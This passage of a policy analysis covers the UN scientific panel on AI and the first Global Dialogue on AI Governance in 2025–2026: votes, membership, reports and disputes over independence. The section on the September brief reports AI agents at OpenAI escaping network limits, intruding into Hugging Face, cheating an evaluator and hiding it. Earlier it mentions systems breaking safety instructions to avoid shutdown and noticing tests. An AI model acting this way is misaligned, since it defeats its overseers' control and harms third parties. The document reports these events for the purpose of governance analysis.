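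The United States let the resolution pass but did not sponsor it. One account names the United States as the sponsor, but the UN General Assembly record of the draft shows that the Assembly's president submitted it. The mistake probably comes from confusion with resolution 78/265 of March 2024, on safe and trustworthy AI, which the United States led under President Biden.

The United States made its opposition plain soon afterwards, in September 2025, when Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the United States as alone in pushing back at the time. Chinese officials, by contrast, argued that AI governance should not become a game for wealthy countries.

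### Forty members and a recorded vote

Guterres opened the call for candidates in the autumn, and it closed on 31 October 2025, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development's *UN Drives Global Cooperation on AI Governance* (2025). More than 2,600 people competed for 40 places. The Assembly had told him to look for people with outstanding expertise in AI and related fields, to balance disciplines, regions and genders, and to include countries at different levels of technological development. UN employees could not serve.

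The UN Secretary-General announced his choices for the scientific panel on 4 February 2026. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists experts from 37 countries. China, Germany and the United States each have two members, the most that the rules allow, and eight members come from African countries. The two Americans are Vipin Kumar, a computer scientist at the University of Minnesota, and Martha Palmer, a retired linguist from the University of Colorado. An Associated Press report in Newsday (2026) identified the Chinese members as Song Haitao, who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai, and Wang Jian, a specialist in cloud computing.

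Eight days later the list went to the General Assembly, and this time the United States asked for a recorded vote. Its delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should return to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and that her government would not hand authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. She also complained about "the non-transparent way" the UN had chosen the members.

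The resolution gives little support to the charge of overreach. The Panel cannot regulate anything, and its experts may not recommend regulations. Lovelace's argument is stronger as a warning about where the process could lead, because paragraph 8 commits governments to seek agreement on AI governance. Her complaint about the selection also has some merit. The Secretary-General held an open call, as the Assembly had required, but the three offices that reviewed the candidates all belong to the UN system. Governments had about a week to examine 40 names, which they could accept or reject only as a whole.

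Ukraine faced the same difficulty, and abstained because there was no separate vote on individual members. Its delegate supported the Panel but objected to one member, Andrei Neznamov, a Russian expert on AI regulation. The delegate said that Neznamov's close links with Russian institutions, including a management role at a large state-owned bank, raised a possible conflict of interest.

The General Assembly appointed the scientific panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia was one of the two abstentions. The members' terms run until 11 February 2029, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026).

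The Secretary-General's list won 117 of the 119 votes cast (98 per cent), excluding abstentions, and would have passed easily under a two-thirds rule. But those 117 states made up only 61 per cent of the 193 member states. Including abstentions, 121 states (63 per cent) took a recorded position, and the other 72 did not take part.

Their absence is hard to interpret. Some small missions cannot staff every meeting, a few states had lost their votes because they owed the UN money, and others may have preferred not to oppose the United States publicly. A bloc's support is also a poor guide to how its members vote. Uruguay's delegate endorsed the list on behalf of the G-77, which has more than 130 members, but dozens of them cannot have voted for it. Paraguay and Tunisia both belong to the group. "Overwhelming" fairly describes the votes cast, but it would be wrong to say that nearly every country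 formally backed the Panel.

Other governments used the debate to tell the new members what they expected. In its full statement, the Group of 77 (2026) regretted that anyone had called a vote, and asked for affordable finance, technology transfer and fair access to data. China's delegate wanted the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Cyprus spoke for the European Union and 15 other states, among them Canada, Israel, South Korea and Ukraine, and said that scientific excellence and independence would be essential to the Panel's legitimacy. The British delegate urged the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures.

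The vote shows that the Assembly can appoint experts and hold meetings without American consent. The United States strongly objected to the Panel, but it went ahead with two American members. A treaty on frontier AI would depend far more on American consent.

### Twenty-one months, and what AI did meanwhile

According to the Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the Panel's members presented a preliminary report when the first Dialogue opened in July 2026. That was about 21 months after the Compact.

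| Step | Date | Months since the Compact |
|---|---|---|
| Global Digital Compact | 22 September 2024 | 0 |
| First consultation with governments | 17 January 2025 | 4 |
| Zero draft | 19 March 2025 | 6 |
| Resolution 79/325 | 26 August 2025 | 11 |
| Appointment of the Panel | 12 February 2026 | 17 |
| Preliminary report | July 2026 | about 21 |

None of these steps was especially slow by UN standards. Governments agreed on the resolution about five months after they first saw a full draft, and the panel's members produced a report within five months of their appointment. The process was slow because the steps happened one after another, with nearly four months before the talks began and more than five between the resolution and the appointments, and a treaty would take even longer.

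AI developers moved much faster. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks each model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, when the facilitators issued their zero draft. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours.

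METR had moved to new and harder tasks by then, so the two figures are not directly comparable and do not show an exact 27-fold gain. The tasks also cover only part of what AI systems do, and a longer time horizon does not translate directly into greater danger. The doubling time gives a rougher but safer comparison. At that pace, time horizons would almost triple in the five and a half months between the resolution and the appointments, and grow about tenfold between annual reports. The Panel can write thematic briefs on subjects of its choice, and publishing them between annual reports is its best way to keep up.

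## The scientific panel's first reports and the dispute over its independence

The Panel's 40 members first met on 3 March 2026 and elected two co-chairs, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa of the Philippines. Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal and co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on AI safety. He won the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science. Ressa is a journalist who co-founded the news site Rappler and won the Nobel Peace Prize.

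The members had four months before the first Dialogue. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online, and published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July. Ressa told journalists at the launch that the members had written it in "about a month and a half", according to the United Nations' machine-generated transcript.

### Procedure, staff and money

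The Assembly's resolution lets the Panel's members form working groups and consult outside experts informally, but it contains little else on procedure. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments settled for a vague text because they could not agree on detailed principles. In the international panels on climate and biodiversity, a plenary of all member states decides the rules on conflicts of interest and the preparation of reports. The facilitators removed a comparable plenary from the AI resolution in June 2025, which left the Panel's members to work out most of their own rules.

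The panel's preliminary report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. Ressa described a stricter standard at the launch, calling the text "the minimum we all agree on" and adding that the most contested findings had needed the most evidence and negotiation. On either account, cautious members moderate the text, so a government can treat its warnings as conservative. But the report does not record which findings divided the members. For example, it sets out competing economic forecasts without showing how many members preferred each.

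The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the secretariat, with staff from ITU, UNESCO and other UN bodies. Oweke writes in the Council on Foreign Relations article that governments had not wanted this office to do the job alone. Nine rapporteurs from across the UN system and three people from the United Nations University supported work on the July report. The three from the university helped edit and draft it, and answered to the Panel on content and to the university on administration.

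The Panel depends on donors because the Assembly provided no separate budget. It thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private philanthropy, for money and help in kind, but does not publish the amounts.

### What the members can know about frontier AI

The Panel can only synthesise existing research, so its members depend on what companies and outside testers publish. In July they raised this problem themselves, saying that developers design most of the safety tests for their own systems and that government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share. Some methods for detecting deception rely on measurements from inside a model, which outsiders can take only if the developer gives them access.

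The members' careers make up for a little of this. The preliminary report lists them by country, without their employers, but several have worked at large AI companies. Joëlle Barral of France has directed research at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel of Germany has been a researcher at Meta, and Wang Jian of China founded the cloud computing arm of Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. Those posts do not show that any of the three personally trained a frontier model.

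For expertise in evaluation, the panel can draw on Bengio, who has led a separate international review of the evidence on frontier AI, and Qinghua Lu of Australia, who specialises in AI engineering and safety. Reviewing other people's tests is useful experience but differs from running them. Members with company experience can judge whether a published claim is plausible, but they serve in a personal capacity and cannot hand over a company's confidential records.

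### The preliminary report of July 2026

The members sorted their findings into seven domains, which the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page lists:

- AI science and its likely course
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
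- management, governance and reliability

Their central warning is that AI's abilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be too hard for AI, the best score rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, it rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026. Many tests were also becoming less useful, because models had memorised the answers to some, scored almost perfectly on others, and could sometimes detect that they were being tested.

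The panel's members wrote that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents, systems that plan and act towards a goal, will not violate their instructions. In laboratory settings, some systems had already broken safety instructions to avoid a shutdown. The members also found no reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems.

Ressa summed up another main finding as "the power is concentrating". These are the figures for 2025:

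| | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Notable AI models produced | 59 | 35 | 13 |

Private companies made 91 per cent of the notable models. At the launch, a journalist said the two countries together had about 90 per cent of all AI computing power, but the data don't support a claim that broad because they cover only known clusters. They also record where the machines are, not who rents them. Even so, a treaty without the United States would leave out three-quarters of the computing power in the largest known clusters.

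Much of the report is about subjects other than frontier AI. The members described a programme in India that had used AI to screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic eye disease, and stressed that it worked because clinics were already in place to treat patients. They cited a field experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school pupils in Türkiye. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better in mathematics practice than pupils without AI, but worse in a later assessment. A tutoring system that gave guided hints raised practice scores by 127 per cent and reduced the harm to later results. The members also estimated that people had turned images of 1.2 million children in 11 developing countries into sexualised deepfakes. They gave examples of translation errors in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, such as software translating "antibiotics" as "insecticides".

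These subjects may help an agreement more than another chapter on frontier AI, because governments with no frontier company to regulate are more likely to read and defend a report that covers their patients, pupils and languages.

### What the members said they did not know

The members devoted a chapter to gaps in the evidence. They could not say whether savings on single tasks would add up to faster economic growth. Cautious forecasts put AI's contribution to productivity at under 1 per cent over ten years, while in one scenario of full automation output rises about tenfold and real wages fall sharply. Evidence on jobs was also mixed. Employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15 per cent relative to other workers, but Danish data showed almost no effect.

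The Panel also found that AI was lowering the expertise needed to make biological weapons, but that the size of this danger was poorly understood. It found little evidence on whether the more than 40 existing types of AI governance instrument worked. This lack of evidence matters for a treaty because negotiators usually borrow from rules that have worked in their own countries.

The members called the general difficulty an "evidence dilemma" because a government that waits for firm proof of a danger could lose its chance to prevent it. They wrote that the length of software tasks AI could complete was doubling every four to seven months, but this estimate was soon out of date. In November, METR put the figure at about 3.6 months.

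The report also shows signs of haste. The summary states that over 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were new "compared to 1945", but a later chapter gives this finding for the United States alone, with 1940 as the starting year. The members also wrote that 118 countries "are not engaged in major AI governance discussions", but the Advisory Body had counted only states that had joined none of seven particular initiatives. Neither error affects the main conclusions, but a hostile government could use such errors to question the rest. The United Nations (2026) says the Panel's first comprehensive report will follow in 2027.

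### Why the co-chairs make no recommendations

Several journalists at the launch asked why the members had found so much danger but proposed nothing. One asked why they had not called for an international body to examine models before release. The members had made no proposals because of the resolution's "non-prescriptive" rule, which both co-chairs also defended on its merits.

Bengio argued that mixing facts with preferences distorts the facts. In his view, if the members recommended policies, governments would fight over the report as they have fought over the wording of climate summaries, and the evidence would suffer. He said that people who had seen those fights had advised the Panel to keep science and policy apart. Ressa added that the report is "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila" because it makes no recommendations.

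A reporter from the news agency AFP objected that climate scientists had explained the problem for decades and it had not worked. Bengio replied that the political job belongs to the Dialogue, and that scientists remain free to campaign outside the Panel, as he and Ressa do. This division of labour is reasonable in principle, but the Dialogue meets for only two days a year, and a government that dislikes the co-chairs' public views can use those views against the Panel's findings.

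The members also came close to recommending policy in places. They wrote that AI agents are a step change "that demands action", that regular talks between frontier developers, governments and scientists are "critical", and that a UN platform is "one promising option" for hosting them. Sceptics may see this last remark as self-interested because it comes from a UN panel with a UN secretariat.

Even milder wording can be mistaken for a proposal. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, an essay on computing power and sovereignty, calls a global AI fund the Panel's "proposed response". The Panel's members had written only that shared financing, including a fund the Secretary-General had proposed, "may help".

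### The September brief on AI agents

Between May and July 2026, AI agents in cybersecurity training and tests at OpenAI got around the limits on their network access. They broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a thematic brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI dated 21 September, adds that the agents communicated between runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. No human directed the individual steps. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, states that no customer data was stolen.

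The brief came out quickly for a UN document. OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that its agents were responsible for the intrusion, five days after Hugging Face reported it, according to *'Warning shots' for AI*, an article by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that campaigns on AI risk. OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical reports on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The Panel's brief followed on 21 September, two months after OpenAI's confirmation. If the Panel had waited for its next annual report, governments would have received the assessment in May 2027. To meet the September date, which fell in the week when heads of government gather in New York, the Panel released an "advance unedited version".

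Bengio said in the United Nations press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) that researchers had long named three conditions for losing control of an AI system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now occurred together outside a laboratory experiment. The Panel used "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer dependably steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. It concluded that stopping these agents does not guarantee that people can stop more capable ones, which may be better at finding loopholes and hiding what they do. It did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen.

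The evidence came from the two companies' disclosures, an investigation by METR, and earlier research on how training can produce unwanted goals. METR's access was unusual but limited. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Pacifici, 2026) reproduces METR's statement that two of its employees and a contractor spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. METR also stated that, apart from the redactions it noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. The Panel's members therefore worked from an investigation that OpenAI had allowed. If a company refused such access after a future incident, they would have only the company's own account to assess.

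This is good evidence of what happened, since OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate an embarrassing failure and an outside team had examined the agents' behaviour. It is weaker evidence about future systems, because the agents ran in a test environment with poor safeguards, and better safeguards might have contained them. The Panel made a similar distinction and acknowledged that the immediate lesson was about neglected cybersecurity.

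The Panel's members noted that AI failures can cross national borders, and that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every new pattern. Together these points are an argument for governments to share incident reports, a duty a treaty could contain, though the members did not propose it. They reviewed how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity handle incidents and presented these methods as options. They also suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of "collective security", a phrase usually associated with the Security Council. Bengio attended a Council meeting on AI two days after the brief came out.

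### Misaligned machines or careless companies?

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, rejected the Panel's framing of the incident. They argued that the agents took harmful shortcuts because OpenAI had given them a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced its rules weakly, not because the system had malfunctioned. In their view, calling this "misalignment" moves the blame from the company to the model and makes ordinary negligence look like a technical mystery.

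The critics also accused the members of writing about agents as if they were people. The brief explains that words such as "cheat" and "try" are shorthand for observable behaviour and do not imply humanlike minds, but elsewhere it describes agents that "willingly took the risk" of losing a reward for the good of the group. The critics replied that a model's written reasoning is plausible text and does not prove a motive.

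Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, had made a related complaint about the July report, whose definition of AI does not mention developers or designers, but conceded that the report attributes harm mainly to "design and deployment decisions".

The critics are right about some of the language, and a company's negligence does not depend on what its model "wanted". But their account of the incident is compatible with the Panel's. Researchers use "misalignment" for this kind of situation, in which a system pursues what its training rewarded and breaks the rules its makers wanted it to follow. A court could hold OpenAI liable, and engineers could still lack a reliable way to train the behaviour out.

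The choice of emphasis affects what governments might negotiate. If the main problem is how models behave, a treaty would need common tests and limits on what developers may build or release. If it is corporate carelessness, domestic liability law and safety inspections could address much of it, and states would mainly need to agree on who pays when the damage crosses a border. The Panel did discuss liability, but saw difficulties in proving causation, defining reasonable care, and covering losses too large for one firm.

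### The Panel and the International AI Safety Report

Bengio also leads the other large international assessment of AI. Its second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), came out in February 2026, five months before the Panel's first report.

| | The Panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | General Assembly resolution, 2025 | AI summit at Bletchley, 2023 |
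| Authors | 40 members from 37 countries, appointed by the Assembly | More than 100 experts, with Bengio as chair |
| Subject | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military | Abilities and risks of general-purpose AI, and ways to manage them |
| Secretariat | UN digital technology office, with ITU, UNESCO and others | UK AI Security Institute |
| Power to demand company data | None | None |
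| Policy recommendations | None | None |

Both groups rely on other people's research. The safety report's writers are closer to the people who test frontier systems, because its secretariat is in a British government institute that evaluates models and its contributors include staff of Apollo Research, a firm that tests AI systems for deception. The Panel has more members from countries with little AI industry, including Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde and Saint Kitts and Nevis, and more expertise on subjects such as children's rights and African languages.

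The two assessments largely agree on frontier AI, partly because the Panel draws on the safety report. It cites the report at least seven times, under two entries in its reference list, including for the "evidence dilemma" and for the point that safety depends on developers' goodwill. Bengio named autonomous agents as a major emerging risk at a conference session in February, according to Digital Watch's summary, *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026). Five months later the Panel called agents a "governance step change". Governments should therefore not treat the two documents as independent confirmation of each other on frontier AI.

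The safety report adds technical depth, while the Panel adds a connection to governments that the report lacks, since the Assembly appointed the Panel's members and they report to the Dialogue. Delegates in UN talks may object that the safety report is a British-run project with no standing there. That objection is harder to make against the Panel, although the United States and Paraguay voted against its appointment. For a treaty on frontier AI, the safety report could usefully analyze the test results and the Panel could present the findings to all 193 states. The two share a chair, which makes this easier but also gives one scientist a good deal of influence.

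### Who can check the Panel's independence?

A week after the July report, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published the first detailed challenge to the Panel's independence, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They objected that outsiders could not check whether the Panel was independent. The Panel had named its donors but not the amounts or conditions of their funding, and had published no declarations of individual members' interests. The researchers wrote that they had no evidence of capture and did not doubt the members' integrity.

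The United Nations answers in its FAQ that members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. As UN "experts on mission", they have also promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. These are real obligations, but the public has to trust that somebody reads the forms and acts on them. Tucker and colleagues compared three other bodies. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses interests ahead of meetings and reports, and the climate panel has a standing committee review them in confidence. They wanted the Panel to follow the European Medicines Agency's example and to adopt rules on when a member must step aside.

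The critics' second worry was that governments might filter the findings. The documents are clearer on this point than the critics allowed. The Panel's members wrote in July that they "exercised full discretion" over what went into their report, and the United Nations stated in September that their findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". A less direct form of influence remains, because the UN office that coordinates the secretariat also works on AI policy and helps to raise the Panel's money. Tucker and colleagues proposed a pooled fund, so that no donor's gift pays for a particular report, and a firewall between the office and the scientific work.

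They also suspected that the research interests of prominent members explained why frontier AI and catastrophic risk took up so much of the report, while everyday harms got "much thinner treatment". The text only partly supports this, since most of its seven domains concern the economy, public services, rights, culture and existing rules. The suspicion became somewhat more plausible in September, when the first brief dealt with loss of control, Bengio's own field. In July the members had listed the environment, child safety and governance instruments as likely subjects for briefs. But they had also promised to respond to pressing events, and the intrusion at Hugging Face became public two weeks after they published the list. The members have not explained how they chose the subject, so the choice could reflect either their research interests or the intrusion.

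The charge about evidence from companies is easier to verify. The July report warns that developers assess their own products, but relies on developers for some of its most striking claims. A personal blog post, flyingpenguin's *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, pointed to a two-page box on the hacking abilities of Mythos, a model made by the American company Anthropic. The box's references confirm the main point. It cites Anthropic's own announcement for the launch of the defensive project built around the model. It also cites a blog post by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and had used Mythos, for a jump in Firefox security fixes. The panel's members should have told readers that interested parties had supplied these claims, even though Mozilla is well placed to count its own fixes and the claims may all be correct.

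Some links between members and companies are just as easy to establish but much harder to interpret. Another box calls open-source AI a "critical pillar" of modern technology and lists Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen among the important models. Nickel, Barral and Wang have worked for Meta, Google and Alibaba respectively. Any survey of open models would include all three, and nothing shows that these members wrote the passage. A public list of members' interests and a record of who drafted each chapter would let readers check whether they did.

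Before the Assembly adopted its resolution, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested allowing no more than three experts with industry ties in each working group and giving companies a separate advisory council. Governments instead chose disclosure and a limit of two members from the same institution.

The most serious accusation came from the British newspaper *Byline Times*, where Ahmed (2026) alleged on 25 September that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the article's headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after the newspaper's investigation.

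Byline Times alleges an indirect conflict, in which a donor who supports the Panel or a member's other work has also put money into an AI company. Even if every tie is as described, how much it matters depends on the type of funding and on whether the member concerned helped write the passages about that company. A donor who owns shares in OpenAI profits from its success, while one who once gave it a grant may not. An acknowledged conflict is a reason to apply safeguards, but it does not by itself show that anyone changed a finding.

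It is also unclear which findings such a bias would favour. The Panel's brief, published four days earlier, was bad publicity for OpenAI because it described neglected security and agents that deceived their evaluators. But Tucker and colleagues argued in their October article that alarming stories about powerful models also work as advertising and distract from corporate liability. Almost any finding would fit one of these theories, so reading the brief for signs of favouritism will not settle whether it was biased.

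The critics have interests of their own, which they and their publisher, Tech Policy Press, disclosed beneath the article. Dignum sat on the Advisory Body that recommended creating the Panel, and the researchers' laboratory receives grants from the European Union and the Swedish Wallenberg Foundation. Tech Policy Press has received money from the Omidyar Network, and the Panel has received money from the Omidyar Network Fund.

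The Panel could easily do the same. It doesn't need a vote in the Assembly to publish a method for weighing evidence, record disagreements and keep public minutes, and the British delegate had asked for much of this on the day the members were appointed. Governments that oppose an AI treaty can use the unpublished interests and undisclosed sums to dismiss the Panel's evidence without answering it. The next annual report is due before the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

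## The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Geneva, July 2026

The president of the General Assembly, Annalena Baerbock, appointed UN ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia to run the first Dialogue. Six months of formal thematic, regional and online consultations began in January 2026. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), the official press release, reports that governments, companies, campaigners, academics and engineers sent more than 1,500 written submissions. More than 500 of these included requests for the process to continue after July.

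The Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July at a conference centre in Geneva. The co-chairs compressed the seven topics in the Assembly's resolution into four discussions: the opportunities and social effects of AI, the gap between countries in access to it, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights. A minister and someone from outside government led each discussion. Gabon's digital minister and a founder of the software company Yellow.ai led the first.

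Governments gave their speeches in two plenary sessions. The first had two hours on Monday morning, according to the timetable in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, and the second had an hour and a half on Tuesday afternoon. The microphone switched off after three minutes for a state and five for a head of government or a group of states. The UN's automatic transcripts show 56 speakers in the two sessions. On Tuesday the co-chairs closed the speakers' list and apologised to the delegations still waiting to speak.

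### Who came, and at what rank

According to the co-chairs' summary, delegations from 163 countries attended the meeting. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* adds that there were more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers, and that more than 1,000 organisations from outside government took part.

Other counts differ widely. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) gives 2,200 participants from over 100 countries. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said on the first morning that more than 4,000 people had registered, so the highest figures probably include people who registered but did not attend.

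Guterres told the opening session that 193 nations were taking part. All 193 UN member states could have attended, but only 163 delegations came, so about 30 states were absent. Turnout was still much broader than at earlier AI forums. The Advisory Body had found that 118 states were in none of the main AI initiatives. If all 163 delegations came from member states, at least 88 of those 118 were in Geneva. But the Advisory Body had mostly counted endorsements of declarations, which commit a government to more than sending a delegation does.

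The presidents of Estonia, Georgia and Iceland spoke, as did the prime ministers of Luxembourg and Eswatini and the head of Libya's Presidential Council. None of their countries builds frontier AI. China sent its industry minister, and France sent its minister for AI. The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House's science and technology office. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes US participation as working-level.

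### What governments and companies said

Strickland's speech was milder than the American attack on the Panel in February, but it was no more favorable to a treaty. According to the UN transcript of the second day, *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, she argued that industry, unlike government, knows where AI development is heading. She concluded that voluntary cooperation between the two was "the only AI security approach agile enough" to keep up. She offered to share American AI with partner countries and spoke of bilateral diplomacy, but did not mention the UN or the Panel before her time ran out.

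A treaty would require governments to supervise companies that, by her account, they do not understand. But governments are poorly informed partly because companies choose what to disclose, and a treaty could make companies disclose more.

China's minister took nearly the opposite position, calling the UN the primary channel for AI governance. According to the first day's transcript, the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, he said all countries had an equal right to develop AI and recommended Chinese open-source models as a cheap way to do so. He wanted global frameworks and standards based on broad consensus, but did not propose a treaty.

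He also invited delegates to a conference in Shanghai later that month. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed an agreement there to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed in 2025. The United States held its own gathering in June, where 34 other countries joined it in a statement on AI and economic growth. Both powers were therefore building their own groups while taking part in the UN's. Smaller states did not feel they had to choose. El Salvador's vice-president told the Dialogue that his country had signed a joint declaration on AI's opportunities and joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on technology supply chains, even though its ambassador was co-chairing the UN meeting.

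Roberto Viola, a senior European Commission official, spoke for the European Union. He said others could learn from the EU's experience with its AI law, and that the law's rules apply only where the risk is too high. He wanted governance to be based on evidence and praised the Panel's work. He asked for a shared commitment that technology should serve everyone, but not for a binding agreement.

Uruguay's delegate, speaking for the G-77 and China, called AI "first and foremost a development issue". The group wanted permanent capacity-building, voluntary financing, technology transfer, and a Dialogue that led to action. Zambia spoke for a smaller group of states that promotes AI capacity-building and has China's support. The group urged governments not to use unilateral economic measures that break international law, which was probably a criticism of American controls on chip exports. It also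 asked countries to share tools for assessing risks and data from safety tests.

A few governments asked for binding rules. Austria's state secretary said voluntary guidelines were not enough: "Good intentions do not stop harm. Rules do." Eswatini's prime minister wanted rules that outsiders could audit and that courts or regulators could enforce. Algeria's minister called for a global agreement. Luxembourg's prime minister said states must be ready to make binding rules wherever voluntary principles fell short, and gave military AI as his example.

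Bahrain was the only country to report work on a treaty. Its minister said it was leading "exploratory work for initiating a study for a global AI treaty initiative" with the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body. This work is far from producing a draft treaty, and Bahrain builds no frontier AI. But such a study could eventually give Bahrain a basis for proposing a negotiating mandate in the General Assembly.

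Other delegates were wary of common rules. Indonesia's minister summed up her country's position as "capacity before compliance". The Dutch minister did not want a single global rulebook and preferred interoperability, the most popular idea of the two days. Under interoperability, countries keep different laws but use compatible definitions, tests and standards, so a company can show compliance in several countries without starting again each time.

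Companies like this idea too. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, said governance had not kept pace with AI over the past year, and warned against a patchwork of rules that nobody could navigate. He called the UN's role indispensable. Governments can cite his speech as some evidence against the claim that industry wants no international rules. But compatible rules would save Microsoft money whether they were strict or lenient, and Smith did not say what they should forbid.

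Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, wanted more. He said the leaders of the top AI companies would like to slow down but felt unable to because of commercial and geopolitical competition, and that international pressure could help all of them move at a safe pace. This is a common reason for a treaty, since a company or country that slows down alone may lose its place to a rival. A treaty would work only if the countries where those companies are based took part.

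### Capacity-building or safety first

Governments were the only group whose written submissions put capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first, according to ITU. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also ranked high, as did the social, economic and cultural effects of AI.

The organisers drew this finding from voluntary submissions, not from a vote or a representative survey. The press release gives no percentages or number of government submissions, and does not explain how the ranking was derived from 1,500 texts. The finding can therefore show a difference in emphasis but not its size. The speeches also suggest this difference, since many ministers from Africa and Asia spoke about electricity, computing power and skills.

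Adding all the submissions together would have hidden this difference, which matters because, of the contributors, only governments can adopt a treaty. Even if every UN member had sent a submission, governments would have supplied only about an eighth of the total, and safety would probably have ranked first.

They care about safety despite their ranking. Malawi's minister said his country had to choose between taking unacceptable risks and being left behind. Lesotho's deputy prime minister pointed out that a state without skilled staff and institutions cannot regulate AI at all. Maria Ressa, the Panel's co-chair, told delegates that most of their countries could not yet test or audit the most advanced systems.

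Some measures would serve both priorities. Cambodia's minister asked for help training regulators, information about new AI capabilities, and cooperation on monitoring incidents. An agreement could fund national testing centres and require their staff to use common methods and share results. Developing countries would gain expertise, and governments worried about frontier AI would have more centres able to spot a dangerous system.

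Money and technology are harder to agree on. Guterres said he would soon send the Assembly his recommendations for a global fund for AI, and ministers from Pakistan and Zimbabwe supported the idea. At a press briefing that day, transcribed in the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Baerbock would not name an amount. Even the G-77 asked only for voluntary financing. The United States has most of the computing power that poorer countries want, and Strickland had presented American AI as something to share through partnerships, not through the UN.

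Another risk is that governments settle for the easier half. A text on training, data and shared computers could win a very large majority without placing any duty on the companies that build frontier AI. To avoid this, supporters of a safety treaty would have to negotiate the two subjects together and make some of the help depend on progress on safety. Developing countries might resent waiting for help while others argued over limits on American and Chinese companies.

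### The AI Child Safety Pledge

States did not adopt the AI Child Safety Pledge in Geneva. Guterres proposed it in his opening speech, with three rules for any AI system that a child can reach:

- Companies must test the system for child safety before release, under independent oversight.
- They must not let it generate sexual images of children, and must detect, report and remove such images.
- When a child shows signs of distress, the system must stop and connect the child to human support.

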